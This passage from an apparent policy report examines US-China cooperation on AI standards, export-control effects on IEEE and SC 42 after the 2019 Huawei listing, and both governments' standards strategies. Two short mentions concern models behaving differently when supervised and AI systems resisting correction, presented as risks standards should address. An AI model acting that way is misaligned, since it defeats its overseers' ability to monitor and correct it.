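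The outline that the project started from sets eight objectives, including familiar ones such as fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. Another is that generated knowledge should pose no catastrophic threat to people, society or the environment, for example by making information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to get. The outline also warns of "uncontrollable model autonomy" and of models that learn to behave differently when people are supervising them.

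One objective, that generated content should "align with mainstream social values and objective laws", resembles the requirement in Chinese regulations that generative AI uphold core socialist values. The fairness objective instead calls for content that fits "various preferences in society", which an American delegation could accept more easily. If both phrases are published, each government will be able to cite the one it prefers.

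The most original part of the outline lists what can go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life and names who should deal with it. For example, it assigns the risks of training with human feedback to data providers and to the companies that develop or fine-tune the model. According to the outline, a model's developer can do little about malicious users, so the companies that offer the product or platform have to manage them. American and Chinese model developers share a commercial interest in that principle, regardless of relations between their governments.

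But the outline had no text under its headings for analysing risks, treating them and choosing safeguards. Companies would need these parts most, and experts are most likely to disagree on them. The 2026 committee draft will have needed text for them.

Chinese coverage tends to present the project as a national success. The headline *Generative AI Risk Governance Now Has a "Chinese Solution"* (Shen, 2026) doesn't mention the partners. The Chinese-language report *China Leads First International Standards Proposal on Generative AI Governance* (Wang and Cao, 2026) does, and adds that China has 155 expert registrations in SC 42, covering all its working groups. That figure can count one person several times, but it still suggests that China has far more people in the drafting groups than its single officer post would imply.

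### Use in China and the United States

The two countries have gone further than publication with three of these texts.

The US and China both use versions of the definition of an AI system in ISO/IEC 22989. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) adapted its definition from that standard and an earlier OECD definition. China's voluntary national terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as ISO/IEC 22989.

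China has also adopted the management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, without changes as GB/T 45081-2024. In the United States, Amazon Web Services was certified to the standard in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. Companies in both countries can therefore manage their AI programmes using the same text, although a few certificates do not show how common this is or whether it has changed what the companies do.

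The United States and China have both linked their own risk management documents to ISO/IEC 23894, but in different ways. NIST published a table that matches its framework to the standard, so that an American company can use both. ANSI recommends the standard to organisations that deploy AI in *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, but this is not evidence that they use it. China issued its own standard, GB/T 46347-2025, in October 2025. According to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), the Chinese standard draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the general ISO method and a Chinese framework for AI safety.

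The Chinese standard adds a scoring system. An assessor examines six areas, from planning to review, and places the organisation on a scale from "Initial" to "Optimization". The risks it treats as central include algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only content that suits their tastes. SESEC expects that European companies that have prepared for the AI Act already do much of what the standard covers.

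SESEC also warns that voluntary Chinese standards often become a condition of doing business, and that this one may too. China plans pilot assessments in software, finance and other sectors, including the defence industry. A method that American experts helped to develop may therefore improve how Chinese arms manufacturers manage AI. The text is public, so it gives them nothing they could not have bought, but an American politician could still cite this example to attack the channel.

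### Is the guidance too vague?

Critics of consensus standards argue that a text acceptable to dozens of countries requires little of companies beyond having a process. People inside SC 42 have made similar complaints. In its 2024 proposal, SAC wrote that, for generative AI, ISO/IEC 23894 lacked detailed risk analysis, ISO/IEC 42001 had no specific safeguards, and no ISO standard identified who was responsible for the risks. SAC had a reason to stress these gaps because it was arguing for a new project, but SC 42 repeated all three in the official ballot form. Filip, whose group had helped develop the proposal, also listed the need for standards with verifiable requirements among the group's key issues.

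Even TS 8200, the most concrete of these texts, leaves important numbers to the user. It defines a stable state as one in which the system's parameters and observable characteristics do not change, but lets each organisation set the tolerance according to its business needs. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the specification and disagree about whether the same robot is stable.

Another reason, besides consensus, is that most of these texts are meant for every kind of organisation, and a single limit on errors could hardly suit both a hospital and a music service. China's scoring system is more exact because China wrote it alone for its own use, but it grades how an organisation manages risk and sets no limit on what a model may do.

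The best reply to the critics is that precise standards need agreed terms first. TS 8200 supplied working definitions of a controller and a control point, so ISO/IEC 42105 could start from them. GB/T 46347 could concentrate on scoring because ISO/IEC 23894 had already described the risk management process. In both cases a later document built on the general text within three years, which is a real benefit, although neither case has yet produced a test that American and Chinese companies both apply.

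Shared terms could also prevent misunderstandings between the two governments. When American safety researchers warn of "loss of control", they often mean an AI system that resists correction. An engineer who learned the subject from TS 8200 may think first of a robot that has lost its network connection. Both fit the specification's definition of an out of control state, because the system fails to carry out instructions. But they need very different remedies, and negotiators who relied on the common term alone could believe they had agreed on a risk when each had a different one in mind.

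## How export controls reach standards work: Huawei and IEEE in 2019

SC 42's joint texts depend on American and Chinese experts sharing unfinished technical work. American law treats some of these exchanges as exports, which can require a government licence. This rule disrupted standards work in May 2019, after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List. IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing research papers, then lifted the ban eleven days later, after Chinese scientists protested.

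IEEE banned Huawei from peer review but never closed its open standards meetings to the company. Accounts of the episode often mistake the peer review ban for a ban on standards work. The more lasting harm to standards work came from American companies, many of which held back for years because they did not know what the law allowed them to say.

### When a conversation counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List. BIS adds foreign companies, institutes and people when specific facts suggest that they act against American national security or foreign policy interests, or are likely to. Anyone sending them the items specified in their entry then needs a licence. Huawei's entry covered everything under the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS would by default refuse a licence, according to its *Release of "Technology" to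 Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020).

The regulations cover technical information as well as goods and software. In its statement of 22 May 2019, IEEE (2019) warned members that an email or conversation in any country could count as a transfer, and that violations could lead to large fines or prison.

A listing restricts even ordinary technical knowledge. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items, are classified as EAR99. Companies can usually send EAR99 items to a Chinese customer without a licence, but they need one if the customer's listing covers those items.

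Before 16 May 2019, an American engineer who had found an unpublished way to reduce interference between Wi-Fi routers could probably have explained it to a Huawei engineer over the phone. She would probably have needed a licence to make the same call after that date.

The regulations do not apply to publicly available information that anyone is free to pass on. They also exclude what people present at a conference or meeting "generally accessible to the interested public", and papers they submit to the organisers of such events. The engineer could therefore present her method at an open meeting with ten Huawei employees in the audience, but she could not explain it privately to one of them.

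The meaning of "open" therefore mattered a lot. IEEE's questions and answers of 24 May 2019 set three conditions for an open meeting. Fees had to be reasonably related to the meeting's cost, the organisers had to intend that all interested and technically qualified people could attend, and attendees had to be free to take notes.

### What Huawei's engineers could do at IEEE

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May. On 19 May, the IEEE Standards Association's *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual* allowed listed companies and their employees to attend public sessions, propose technology, join the discussion and vote. Other members could discuss and vote on Huawei's proposals. On 20 May, BIS issued a temporary licence for work with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies. The association reissued its statement on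 23 May with essentially the same rules.

IEEE's statement of 22 May covered its other activities, including journals. Because a manuscript under review is not yet public, IEEE decided that Huawei employees could not see or review other authors' work until a journal had accepted it. Reviewers mainly advise journals on what to accept, so this amounted to a ban. Huawei's own authors could still submit papers, but IEEE's reviewers could offer them substantive technical comments only after acceptance.

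| Activity of a Huawei engineer | Guidance of 19–24 May | Guidance of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Attend an open standards meeting, propose a method and vote | Yes | Yes |
| Join a technical discussion in a closed meeting | No | No |
| Discuss logistics or elections in a leadership meeting | Yes | Yes |
| Chair a technical group | Yes, but someone else should accept technical submissions | Yes, and could receive submissions meant for an open group or for publication |
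| Submit a paper to a journal | Yes | Yes |
| Review another author's paper before acceptance | No | Yes |

A Huawei engineer in an IEEE working group on Wi-Fi could therefore do most of her standards work throughout. She could present a proposal at a public session, answer American members' questions and vote on the result. But under the May guidance, the chair could exclude her from all of a closed meeting that mixed technical and administrative topics, to avoid opening and closing the session repeatedly.

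IEEE also gave no assurance about private conversations. It told members to ask their own lawyers about anything said outside open sessions. A cautious American engineer might therefore debate a proposal with a Huawei colleague in the meeting but avoid discussing it over dinner. Such caution could weaken the relationships for which some people value standards bodies, because much of the contact between members is informal. In 1946, Soviet embassy staff kept delegates apart from their Western colleagues, and the threat of prosecution could have a similar effect.

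If a Huawei subsidiary was not itself on the list, IEEE did not restrict its employees in groups where people took part as individuals. In groups where companies were the members, IEEE treated those employees like Huawei's own, because Huawei could take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote.

### The Chinese protest and the reversal

On 28 May, IEEE warned the editors of its roughly 200 journals of "severe legal implications" if they kept using Huawei reviewers, according to KrASIA's *IEEE ignites backlash after barring Huawei-related scientists from peer review*. Zhang Haixia, a Peking University professor, resigned from the editorial boards of two IEEE publications. In a letter that Asia Times quoted, she said she would stay away until IEEE restored "our common professional integrity". Liu Yiqun of Tsinghua University also left, writing that if IEEE would not keep out of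 politics, "I choose to be free of the IEEE" (Yicai Global's *Leading Chinese Scholars Quit IEEE Board Amid Huawei Review Ban*).

On 30 May, the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's leading computer science society, urged its more than 50,000 members not to submit papers to the IEEE Communications Society's journals and conferences or review for them (South China Morning Post's *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest*). Du Zide, a senior CCF official, acknowledged that this might affect individual experts' contributions but said it was necessary to "say no to the unfairness" (CGTN's *China Computer Federation to cut ties with division of IEEE*).

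Zhao (2019), in *China's leading computer science research group tells members to stay away*, reported that the federation suspended ties temporarily, and only with IEEE's Communications Society. The boycott covered papers, events and peer review, but the federation did not call on Chinese engineers to leave IEEE's standards groups.

IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, also criticized the decision, telling China Youth Daily that he had not known how IEEE reached it and that it violated the "fundamental values of the academic community", according to Sixth Tone (2019).

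On 2 June, IEEE lifted the restrictions on editing and peer review. IEEE's president, José Moura, wrote in *A message from the IEEE President* (2019) that IEEE had acted quickly to protect volunteers from legal risk and had asked the US government for clarification. The government answered that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publication activities, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. In its revised questions and answers of 2 June 2019, IEEE explained that reviewing and editing fell under the exclusion for published information.

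The new statement (IEEE, 2019) was also worded more carefully. The first version had used "Listed Person" for both a listed company and its employees, and had forbidden such a person to order an IEEE coffee mug from the United States. The new one distinguished employees from the company and let employees have a mug delivered to their homes.

In *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation*, Tang (2019) quotes IEEE as announcing that members could take part in "all of the activities of the IEEE", regardless of their employer. This was an exaggeration. IEEE's rules still kept Huawei employees out of closed technical discussions, so the reversal changed very little for standards work.

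The protest probably made IEEE seek an answer sooner, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the government's clarification. BIS did not change the regulations during those eleven days. IEEE had first interpreted the exclusion for publications too narrowly, which is understandable. Its volunteers might have faced prosecution if it wrongly admitted a reviewer, a more serious risk than the goodwill it would lose by wrongly excluding one. American companies faced the same imbalance in standards meetings and had less reason than IEEE to take the risk for a Chinese competitor.

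### American companies hold back

BIS made matters less clear in August 2019. It listed 46 more Huawei affiliates, bringing the total to 114, and dropped the temporary permission for 5G standards, saying existing rules were enough. It also posted its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development Context*. The opinion gave examples of activities that would need a licence if a listed company took part, such as disclosing controlled technology in a non-public working group, uploading it to a closed document site, or putting it in a draft position paper not intended for publication.

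SC 42 looks a lot like those examples, since national bodies nominate its experts and ISO limits access to its working documents. IEEE could cite its open meetings, but an American who described an unpublished test method to an SC 42 working group with a Huawei member might have needed a licence.

The law would also have affected the two organisations differently. IEEE is a New York corporation, so it enforced American law by restricting its Chinese members. ISO is based in Geneva, but its American participants still have to follow American law wherever they meet. Americans in SC 42 were likely to say less or stay away, while Huawei's engineers carried on as before.

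Something like this seems to have happened in telecommunications. ANSI's *New rule from Commerce Department enables US companies to more fully engage* (2020) describes companies that were unsure whether they could still participate where Huawei was present. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral in June 2020 said that some American engineers did not engage and that Huawei gained a stronger voice. *Department of Commerce Gives Industry What it asked for*, a 2022 commentary on a standards law site, said that many American companies believed they had to leave the bodies whose standards they most wanted to influence.

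This was a bad time for American companies to be absent from standards work. Perez and Chen reported in 2020 that Chinese companies had made an estimated 35 percent of declarations of patents essential to 5G, compared with roughly 13 percent for American companies. A company that owns such a patent can earn royalties from everyone who uses the standard.

BIS (2024) acknowledged that companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies and that some bodies now saw the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The problem had spread beyond Huawei, because companies also had to know whether anyone else in the group was on the list. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

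None of these sources shows how many engineers left or which standards suffered, and much of the evidence comes from companies and standards bodies that were asking for looser rules. Still, BIS agreed with the critics even though it had an interest in defending its own controls, which makes their complaint more credible. There is little comparable evidence for AI. By 2024, the American delegation was voting regularly in SC 42, and the committee backed an American and a Chinese expert as co-editors of the same project.

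### Three changes to the rules

BIS relaxed its rules for standards work in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the information | Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates | Most parties on the Entity List | Anyone, including companies under military end-user controls |
| Type of work | Writing or revising a standard in a body that meets a government definition | Any standards work meant to lead to a published standard | The same, plus work on standards already published |
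| What Americans may share | Low-level technology | Low-level technology and software, and some cryptography | No change |
| Legal effect | No licence needed | No licence needed | The regulations do not apply |

"Low-level" here means EAR99 items, or items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. Technology under stricter controls, such as the technology for making advanced AI chips, is still not exempt.

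The 2020 rule withdrew the advisory opinion, but its permission covered only Huawei. In *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), BIS reported that most of the 22 relevant comments said this still left American companies uncertain. The 2022 rule extended the permission to the rest of the list, and BIS asked whether it was broad enough for AI standards. But the rule removed only the licence requirement that came from an ordinary listing. More than 400 entities added since June 2020 also faced other restrictions, so companies still had to check who was taking part and why BIS had listed them.

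The 2024 rule mostly solved this by exempting standards work, whoever takes part. It also confirmed that a standard sold for a fee still counts as published if anyone interested can pay it, which matters for ISO because it sells its standards.

Suppose an American expert in SC 42 wants to show a working group an unpublished EAR99 method for measuring errors in image recognition, and one member works for a listed Chinese AI company other than Huawei. In late 2019 she would probably have needed a licence. The 2020 rule would not have helped, because it covered only Huawei. From September 2022 she could have shared the method without a licence if the company had an ordinary listing. Since July 2024 she has not needed to know who employs her colleagues, as long as the committee intends to publish the result. She could also share EAR99 test software with them, which the 2020 rule did not allow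 even for Huawei.

The current exemption also covers applying a standard and checking whether a product conforms to it. American and Chinese engineers could therefore compare how they run a published test, which SC 42 would need for its standards to produce comparable results.

BIS eased the restrictions for national security reasons, which were also why Washington had imposed them, and not to improve relations with China. It argued that when Americans stayed away from standards work, other countries would write the standards and American companies would have to build products to match. It therefore called the loss of American leadership in standards a national security threat that "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology. It applied the same reasoning to civil aviation, where American and Russian agencies both take part in the UN body that sets safety standards.

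### Chinese AI companies and their subsidiaries

BIS has also listed some of China's best-known AI organisations, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek in October 2019, the model developer Zhipu AI in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. It sometimes removes names too, and Caixin (2025, in Chinese) reported that it removed one Chinese entity in November 2025. China would naturally draw experts for its AI standards work from companies and institutes like these, so the 2024 exemption matters more for SC 42 than the original dispute over Huawei did.

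In September 2025, BIS issued an "Affiliates Rule" that could extend the restrictions to many more companies by applying them to any business at least 50 percent owned by a listed company. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the two governments' trade truce.

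If the rule took effect, IEEE could no longer rely on its 2019 answer about employees of unlisted subsidiaries. American participants would need to know who owned a colleague's employer, which is much harder to find out than whether the employer is on a list. The 2024 exemption applies regardless of the recipient, so it would protect low-level exchanges in standards work, but not a private conversation about unpublished research unrelated to a standard. Some engineers' legal position therefore depends partly on trade talks in which standards are a minor concern.

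### How durable the channel proved

The episode can be read as showing that the channel is fragile, since one country's law could disrupt an organisation with members around the world. IEEE's guidance applied to its activities in every country and treated scientists according to their employer rather than their conduct. BIS can also withdraw its exemption without seeking public comment, because export rules are exempt from the usual procedure. Chinese members could reasonably conclude that their position in IEEE depends on US government decisions.

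The other reading is that the channel is robust. IEEE's open standards meetings continued, the ban on reviewers lasted eleven days, and each later rule gave engineers more freedom than the one before. In November 2023, the China Computer Federation and the IEEE Computer Society also renewed a cooperation agreement first signed in 2009, according to CCF (2023), though this was not the IEEE society that the federation had boycotted.

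IEEE's quick reversal is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because it concerned journals rather than standards work. American companies waited thirteen months for the first rule that let them share unpublished technology with Huawei in standards work generally, and more than five years for one that freed them from checking the other participants. An organisation with closed working groups, like SC 42, would lose more than IEEE if BIS withdrew these rules.

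However, BIS began to relax the rules in Trump's first term, a year after it listed Huawei, and continued under Biden. Officials in both administrations decided that American companies would lose more by staying out of standards committees than China would gain from their participation. This judgment is a more durable basis for the channel than goodwill, but it would weaken if US officials came to believe that they could set AI standards with allies alone.

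The exemption also protects harmless subjects better than dangerous ones. An American expert can discuss definitions or routine test methods with colleagues from a listed company. But she would still need a licence to explain a test if that meant revealing unpublished technology that BIS controls for national security reasons, even if the whole group wanted to publish the standard.

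## How both governments use standards as instruments of power

BIS loosened its export rules for standards work because US officials wanted American companies to help write the standards that the rest of the world uses. The Chinese government has wanted the same for its own companies since at least 2013, when an official plan for connected devices called for "fighting for" leadership posts in international bodies. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study that Congress ordered NIST to commission, traces how that ambition grew into a national strategy. The United States published its own strategy in 2023. A government that wants influence for political reasons may still have to win it with engineering arguments, so motives alone do not make a committee's work political.

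### How participants gain influence

Someone who holds a post in a standards body can often decide which draft the group discusses and how long it debates, but cannot dictate the text. Chinese experts hold many more posts than they did twenty years ago, and Americans hold fewer. In the table, the ITU figures come from SESEC and the ISO figures from Exovera. ITU-T is the part of the ITU that writes standards, and a rapporteur there leads work on one topic.

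| Posts | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T chairs and vice-chairs | 2001–04 to 2021 | 1 → 25 | 22 → 5 |
| ITU-T rapporteurs | 2001–04 to 2021 | 3 → 89 | 60 → 16 |
| ISO committee secretariats | 2012 to 2022 | 51 → 76 | 119 → 92 |
| ISO working group convenors | 2012 to 2021 | 75 → 226 | 534 → 421 |

The ITU figures make China look more powerful than it is. An ITU-T study group can have five or more vice-chairs, so nearly every country that wants a vice-chair post gets one. Each group has only one chair, and China held one of the eleven chairs in the period that began in 2022.

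A country with many experts can follow every working group and comment early, when a draft is easiest to change. China's mirror committee for SC 42 recruited 23 more experts for the international work in 2024 and had 106 by July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). But the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) points out that a small, driven team can achieve far more than a large, disorganised one.

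A government can also gain influence by proposing a subject before anyone else does. In 2013 China suggested that JTC 1 study smart cities, which use networked sensors and data to run public services. JTC 1 set up a study group and gave both leading posts to staff of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). Two years later it created a permanent working group, and Exovera found in 2022 that every convenor and secretary of that group had been Chinese. China got these posts without having to defeat a rival, because it had asked first and the other members agreed.

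Coordinated voting is harder to document. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, so Chinese companies cannot outvote anyone there by acting together. They could do so in bodies where companies vote, and ITIF (2021) describes an "alarming accusation" that Chinese representatives vote as a bloc for the outcome Beijing prefers. In the best-known case, from 2016, the large Chinese computer maker Lenovo at first backed a 5G coding method favoured by the American company Qualcomm instead of Huawei's. Two years later, Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of disloyalty, and its founder replied that Chinese companies should stand together. Chinese companies therefore do face pressure to vote as a bloc, but Lenovo did not initially do so.

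A company gains most directly when a standard requires a technique it has patented. SESEC reports that Huawei had applied for more patents essential to 5G than any other company. But companies declare for themselves which of their patents are essential, and one patent on a basic technique can be worth more than hundreds on minor details. Patents probably matter less in SC 42, since it is hard to patent a definition or a risk management procedure.

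### Beijing's plan and what it rewards

In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Standardization Development Outline, which grew out of a research project called China Standards 2035. The outline presents standards as a way to make China more competitive, support innovation and open the country to the world. It emphasizes five fields of new technology, including AI. Chinese standards policy as a whole therefore no longer counts as low politics, although the wording of a particular standard still may.

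Earlier failures help explain the strategy. In the mid-2000s China promoted its own alternatives to Wi-Fi and the DVD, and neither caught on internationally. A Chinese method is more likely to reach foreign markets as part of an ISO or ITU standard than as part of a purely Chinese one.

The Chinese state helps fund this work. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) lists subsidies for patent applications and research among the state's measures, along with efforts to place Chinese nationals in senior posts. Local governments also pay organisations that help write standards. In March 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,700, to an organisation that took part in writing an international standard.

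A payment of that size would cover little of an engineer's time on a three-year project, but it rewards quantity. Exovera reports that some government offices encouraged contributors to split one submission into several. Experts in international bodies complained of large numbers of weak Chinese proposals, many of them not technical at all.

Official forms encourage the same habit. SAC, China's national standards body, has asked its committees to report the number of posts they hold, experts they have registered, international standards they have led and people they have sent to meetings. A committee could do well on all of these measures without improving the text of any standard.

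Much of China's AI standards work runs through CESI and the mirror committee, which had 602 member companies and 27 working groups by July 2025. The group responsible for international work planned to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones and take leading roles in governance, trustworthiness and data. China's industry ministry had set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) concludes that China treats AI standardization as "a core instrument of national industrial and technology policy".

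China can lead work on an international standard without adopting the result at home. In December 2025 China's mirror committee discussed a national standard on the risks of generative AI, the same subject as SC 42's draft TS 25568, a joint project led by a Chinese expert. Engineers from Alibaba Cloud were working on both documents. They borrowed the international draft's framework for the Chinese standard, but expected to change the technical content so much that it would not count as even a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard before SC 42 finished, partly to gain a first-mover advantage. American and Chinese companies could therefore end up with standards that cover the same topics but set different requirements.

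### What China counts as "led"

China's market regulator, SAMR, said at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to the Chinese-language report *China Leads Development of 78 International AI Standards* (Wang, 2026), 29 of these are basic standards on subjects such as data governance and human–computer interaction. The other 49 apply AI to particular industries, including manufacturing and smart cities, and China has 15 technical organisations working on them.

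In December 2025 SESEC listed eleven Chinese-led projects in SC 42, six published and five in progress. Even if China has started a few more there since, most of the 78 must belong to other ISO and IEC committees.

"Led" also covers work at different stages. Economic Daily's *China Has Now Led the Development of 78 International AI Standards* (2026), also in Chinese, includes ISO/IEC 5259-4, a published standard on data quality, among the 78. Wang and Cao report that SAMR's examples also included a smart-city project that had only just been approved. Treating all 78 as finished standards would therefore overstate what China has published.

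Leading a project also doesn't mean writing the standard alone. SESEC's eleven Chinese-led projects include the standard on measuring AI performance, for which SC 42 backed a Chinese and an American co-editor in 2024. Experts from 16 countries are working on the smart-city project. SAC's forms separate standards that China led from those it only took part in, but the public figures don't include a definition of either category. An American agency that counted the same way could also claim the performance standard.

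SAMR said nearly 400 Chinese experts were registered for AI work across ISO and IEC. Its figure of 155 for SC 42 counts registrations, while SESEC's figure of 106 in July 2025 counted experts, so the difference does not mean 49 more people had joined.

Chinese influence in SC 42 has nevertheless grown. In August 2022, Exovera found Chinese editors on five of the committee's 32 current projects, including one shared with an American, and concluded that China was not particularly influential. By December 2025, Chinese convenors led two of SC 42's working groups, on data and on computational approaches. CESI's vice president, Fan Kefeng, told Economic Daily that European bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 and that it had become a technical reference for assessing whether AI systems comply with EU rules. If he is right, that is a greater success than any number of committee posts, but it depended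 on Europeans finding the text useful.

### American strategy and European rules

American companies pay for much of their country's standards work and want to keep doing so. When NIST asked for evidence on Chinese influence for the study Congress had ordered, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NIST Development of International Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2022) argued that standards led by the private sector best served American policy goals. It called state-directed approaches, including China's, disruptive to inherently global technologies. The Chamber represents companies that benefit from the private model, but its letter also shows that American business saw no conflict between commercial standards and national policy.

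The Biden administration's 2023 National Standards Strategy says that better American engagement will lead to standards that "reflect our values, and help U.S. industry compete on a level playing field". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) describes the strategy's aim as stronger American leadership and competitiveness. The strategy also calls good-faith work on technical merits the lifeblood of standards bodies.

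A July 2024 plan for carrying out the strategy proposed incentives to take part in standards work. Exovera had already recommended grants and tax relief for small businesses, and funding for more meetings in the United States. Washington was therefore considering subsidies while it criticised China's. However, a grant to attend meetings is less likely to produce needless proposals than a payment for each standard. The United States Studies Centre cites a Brookings warning that a broad reading of "national security" in the strategy could weaken the American commitment to standards led by those who use them.

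The Trump administration uses harsher language. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and counter authoritarian influence.

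A month earlier, the Commerce Department had turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI mostly tests models and works with developers on security. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, partly to strengthen American leadership in international bodies.

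American participation has not matched the ambition. The United States Studies Centre found that the United States had lost leadership posts in ISO and belonged to slightly fewer committees, while other large Western countries had joined more. The number of American secretariats was already falling before BIS listed Huawei in 2019, so uncertainty about export controls cannot fully explain the decline.

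The American government can still mobilise behind a candidate when it considers a post important enough. President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken publicly backed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American candidate to lead the ITU in 2022. She won 139 votes from the 172 countries present and replaced Houlin Zhao of China (Klotz 2023, *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*). The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank, had accused Zhao of deepening the ITU's ties to Beijing and promoting China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

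A December 2022 EU regulation allows only national standards bodies to take certain decisions about standards that the European Commission requests, including whether to accept the request and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. The main target was ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, where companies vote, including some with American or Chinese parents. Those companies may still help draft the standards. The rule matters less for the AI Act's standards because CEN and CENELEC already voted through national bodies. But it shows that the EU sees foreign companies in general, not only Chinese ones, as a possible threat to its control over standards that support its laws.

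### Facial recognition at the ITU

The dispute that the AI Action Plan refers to began in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance in cities and vehicles. Two months earlier, BIS had put Dahua, which makes surveillance cameras, on the Entity List over human rights abuses against Muslims in Xinjiang.

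Critics worry that such a standard will have most effect in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, where governments often adopt the ITU's voluntary standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. A standard for connecting street cameras to a database of faces could therefore spread a method of policing along with the equipment, and it would help companies whose products already follow it. Some engineering choices are also political. A system can compare each passer-by with a short list of wanted people and delete everyone else, or it can store every face for later searches. A standard that requires long-term storage makes a decision that many countries would leave to their parliaments.

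The commercial explanation is that camera makers propose camera standards for the same reason that telephone makers propose telephone standards. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), from DiploFoundation and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, covers the facial recognition proposal in a series of case studies that also includes Chinese work on 5G, self-driving vehicles and quantum technology. Alongside those cases, the proposal looks more like standards work for one product line among many than a special campaign.

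The ITU's procedures strengthen the critics' case. According to the United States Studies Centre, the ITU's faster and more common approval process lets a proposed standard pass if nobody comments within a month of its circulation. Exovera examined 2,766 ITU-T projects from 2017 to 2022 and found only two that the ITU had refused to approve. In the group working on AI for multimedia, China had proposed every AI project and supplied both rapporteurs. A Chinese proposal could therefore become an ITU standard mainly because no other country cared enough to object, which is much less likely in SC 42.

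Other countries can object when they do care. In 2019 Huawei and its partners, including two state-owned telecommunications companies and China's industry ministry, proposed a redesign of the internet's basic rules called "New IP". Huawei said future uses of the internet would need it. Opponents argued it would split the internet, and that more open technical bodies should consider it first. The US Telecommunications Industry Association added that it was contrary to American interests. In December 2020 the responsible ITU study group voted to accept no projects on New IP and banned discussion of it until March 2022. Engineers had good technical objections to New IP, but banning discussion of it was a political way to end the argument.

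### What the studies count

Klotz made the most careful count of proposals. He collected the written contributions that members submitted to ITU-T's eleven study groups between 2000 and September 2022. After removing those without a clear author and merging different spellings of the same name, he had 49,076 contributions from 807 companies, governments and other organisations. He assigned each company to the country of its headquarters. The Chinese share of contributions rose from about 4 percent in 2002 to 31 percent in 2010 and 55 percent in 2021.

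The timing partly supports both sides of the argument. Most of the first increase came before Xi Jinping took power, while Huawei and ZTE were growing into leading suppliers of telecommunications equipment, so it looks like the result of China entering the field late. In Exovera's similar count, the share was fairly stable at about a third from 2013 to 2018, then jumped to 53 percent by 2021. The China Standards 2035 project began in 2018, so the later rise fits a government campaign better, although work on 5G was also at its height.

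In Klotz's data, the 78 Chinese contributors to the ITU submitted an average of 217 documents each, compared with 34 for the 132 American contributors. South Korea's 15 contributors averaged almost 400, so a country can submit many documents without having China's political system.

Such counts give a complete draft standard the same weight as a small correction, and they do not show which proposals the study groups accepted. The choice of baseline can also greatly change how powerful China appears. Of the 2,766 projects that Exovera examined, Chinese organisations were named supporters of 646, or 23 percent. But 1,774 projects had no named supporters at all. Without those, the Chinese share is 646 out of 992, or 65 percent.

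The United States Studies Centre compared each country's share of leadership posts in ISO and IEC with its patents and scientific articles. China's ISO posts rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, but China still had fewer than its patents or articles would predict, while European countries had more. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 84 percent of ISO's posts. The Centre concluded that any "capture" of the two organisations was not yet apparent. It acknowledged that Chinese subsidies may have inflated the number of patents and articles, which would make China look more underrepresented than it is.

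The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021), which drew on interviews with specialists and membership data, also found no cause for concern at the time about unfair Chinese influence. People who work in standards bodies have a reason to defend them, but they would also be among the first to notice if Chinese delegates had begun to get their way without good arguments.

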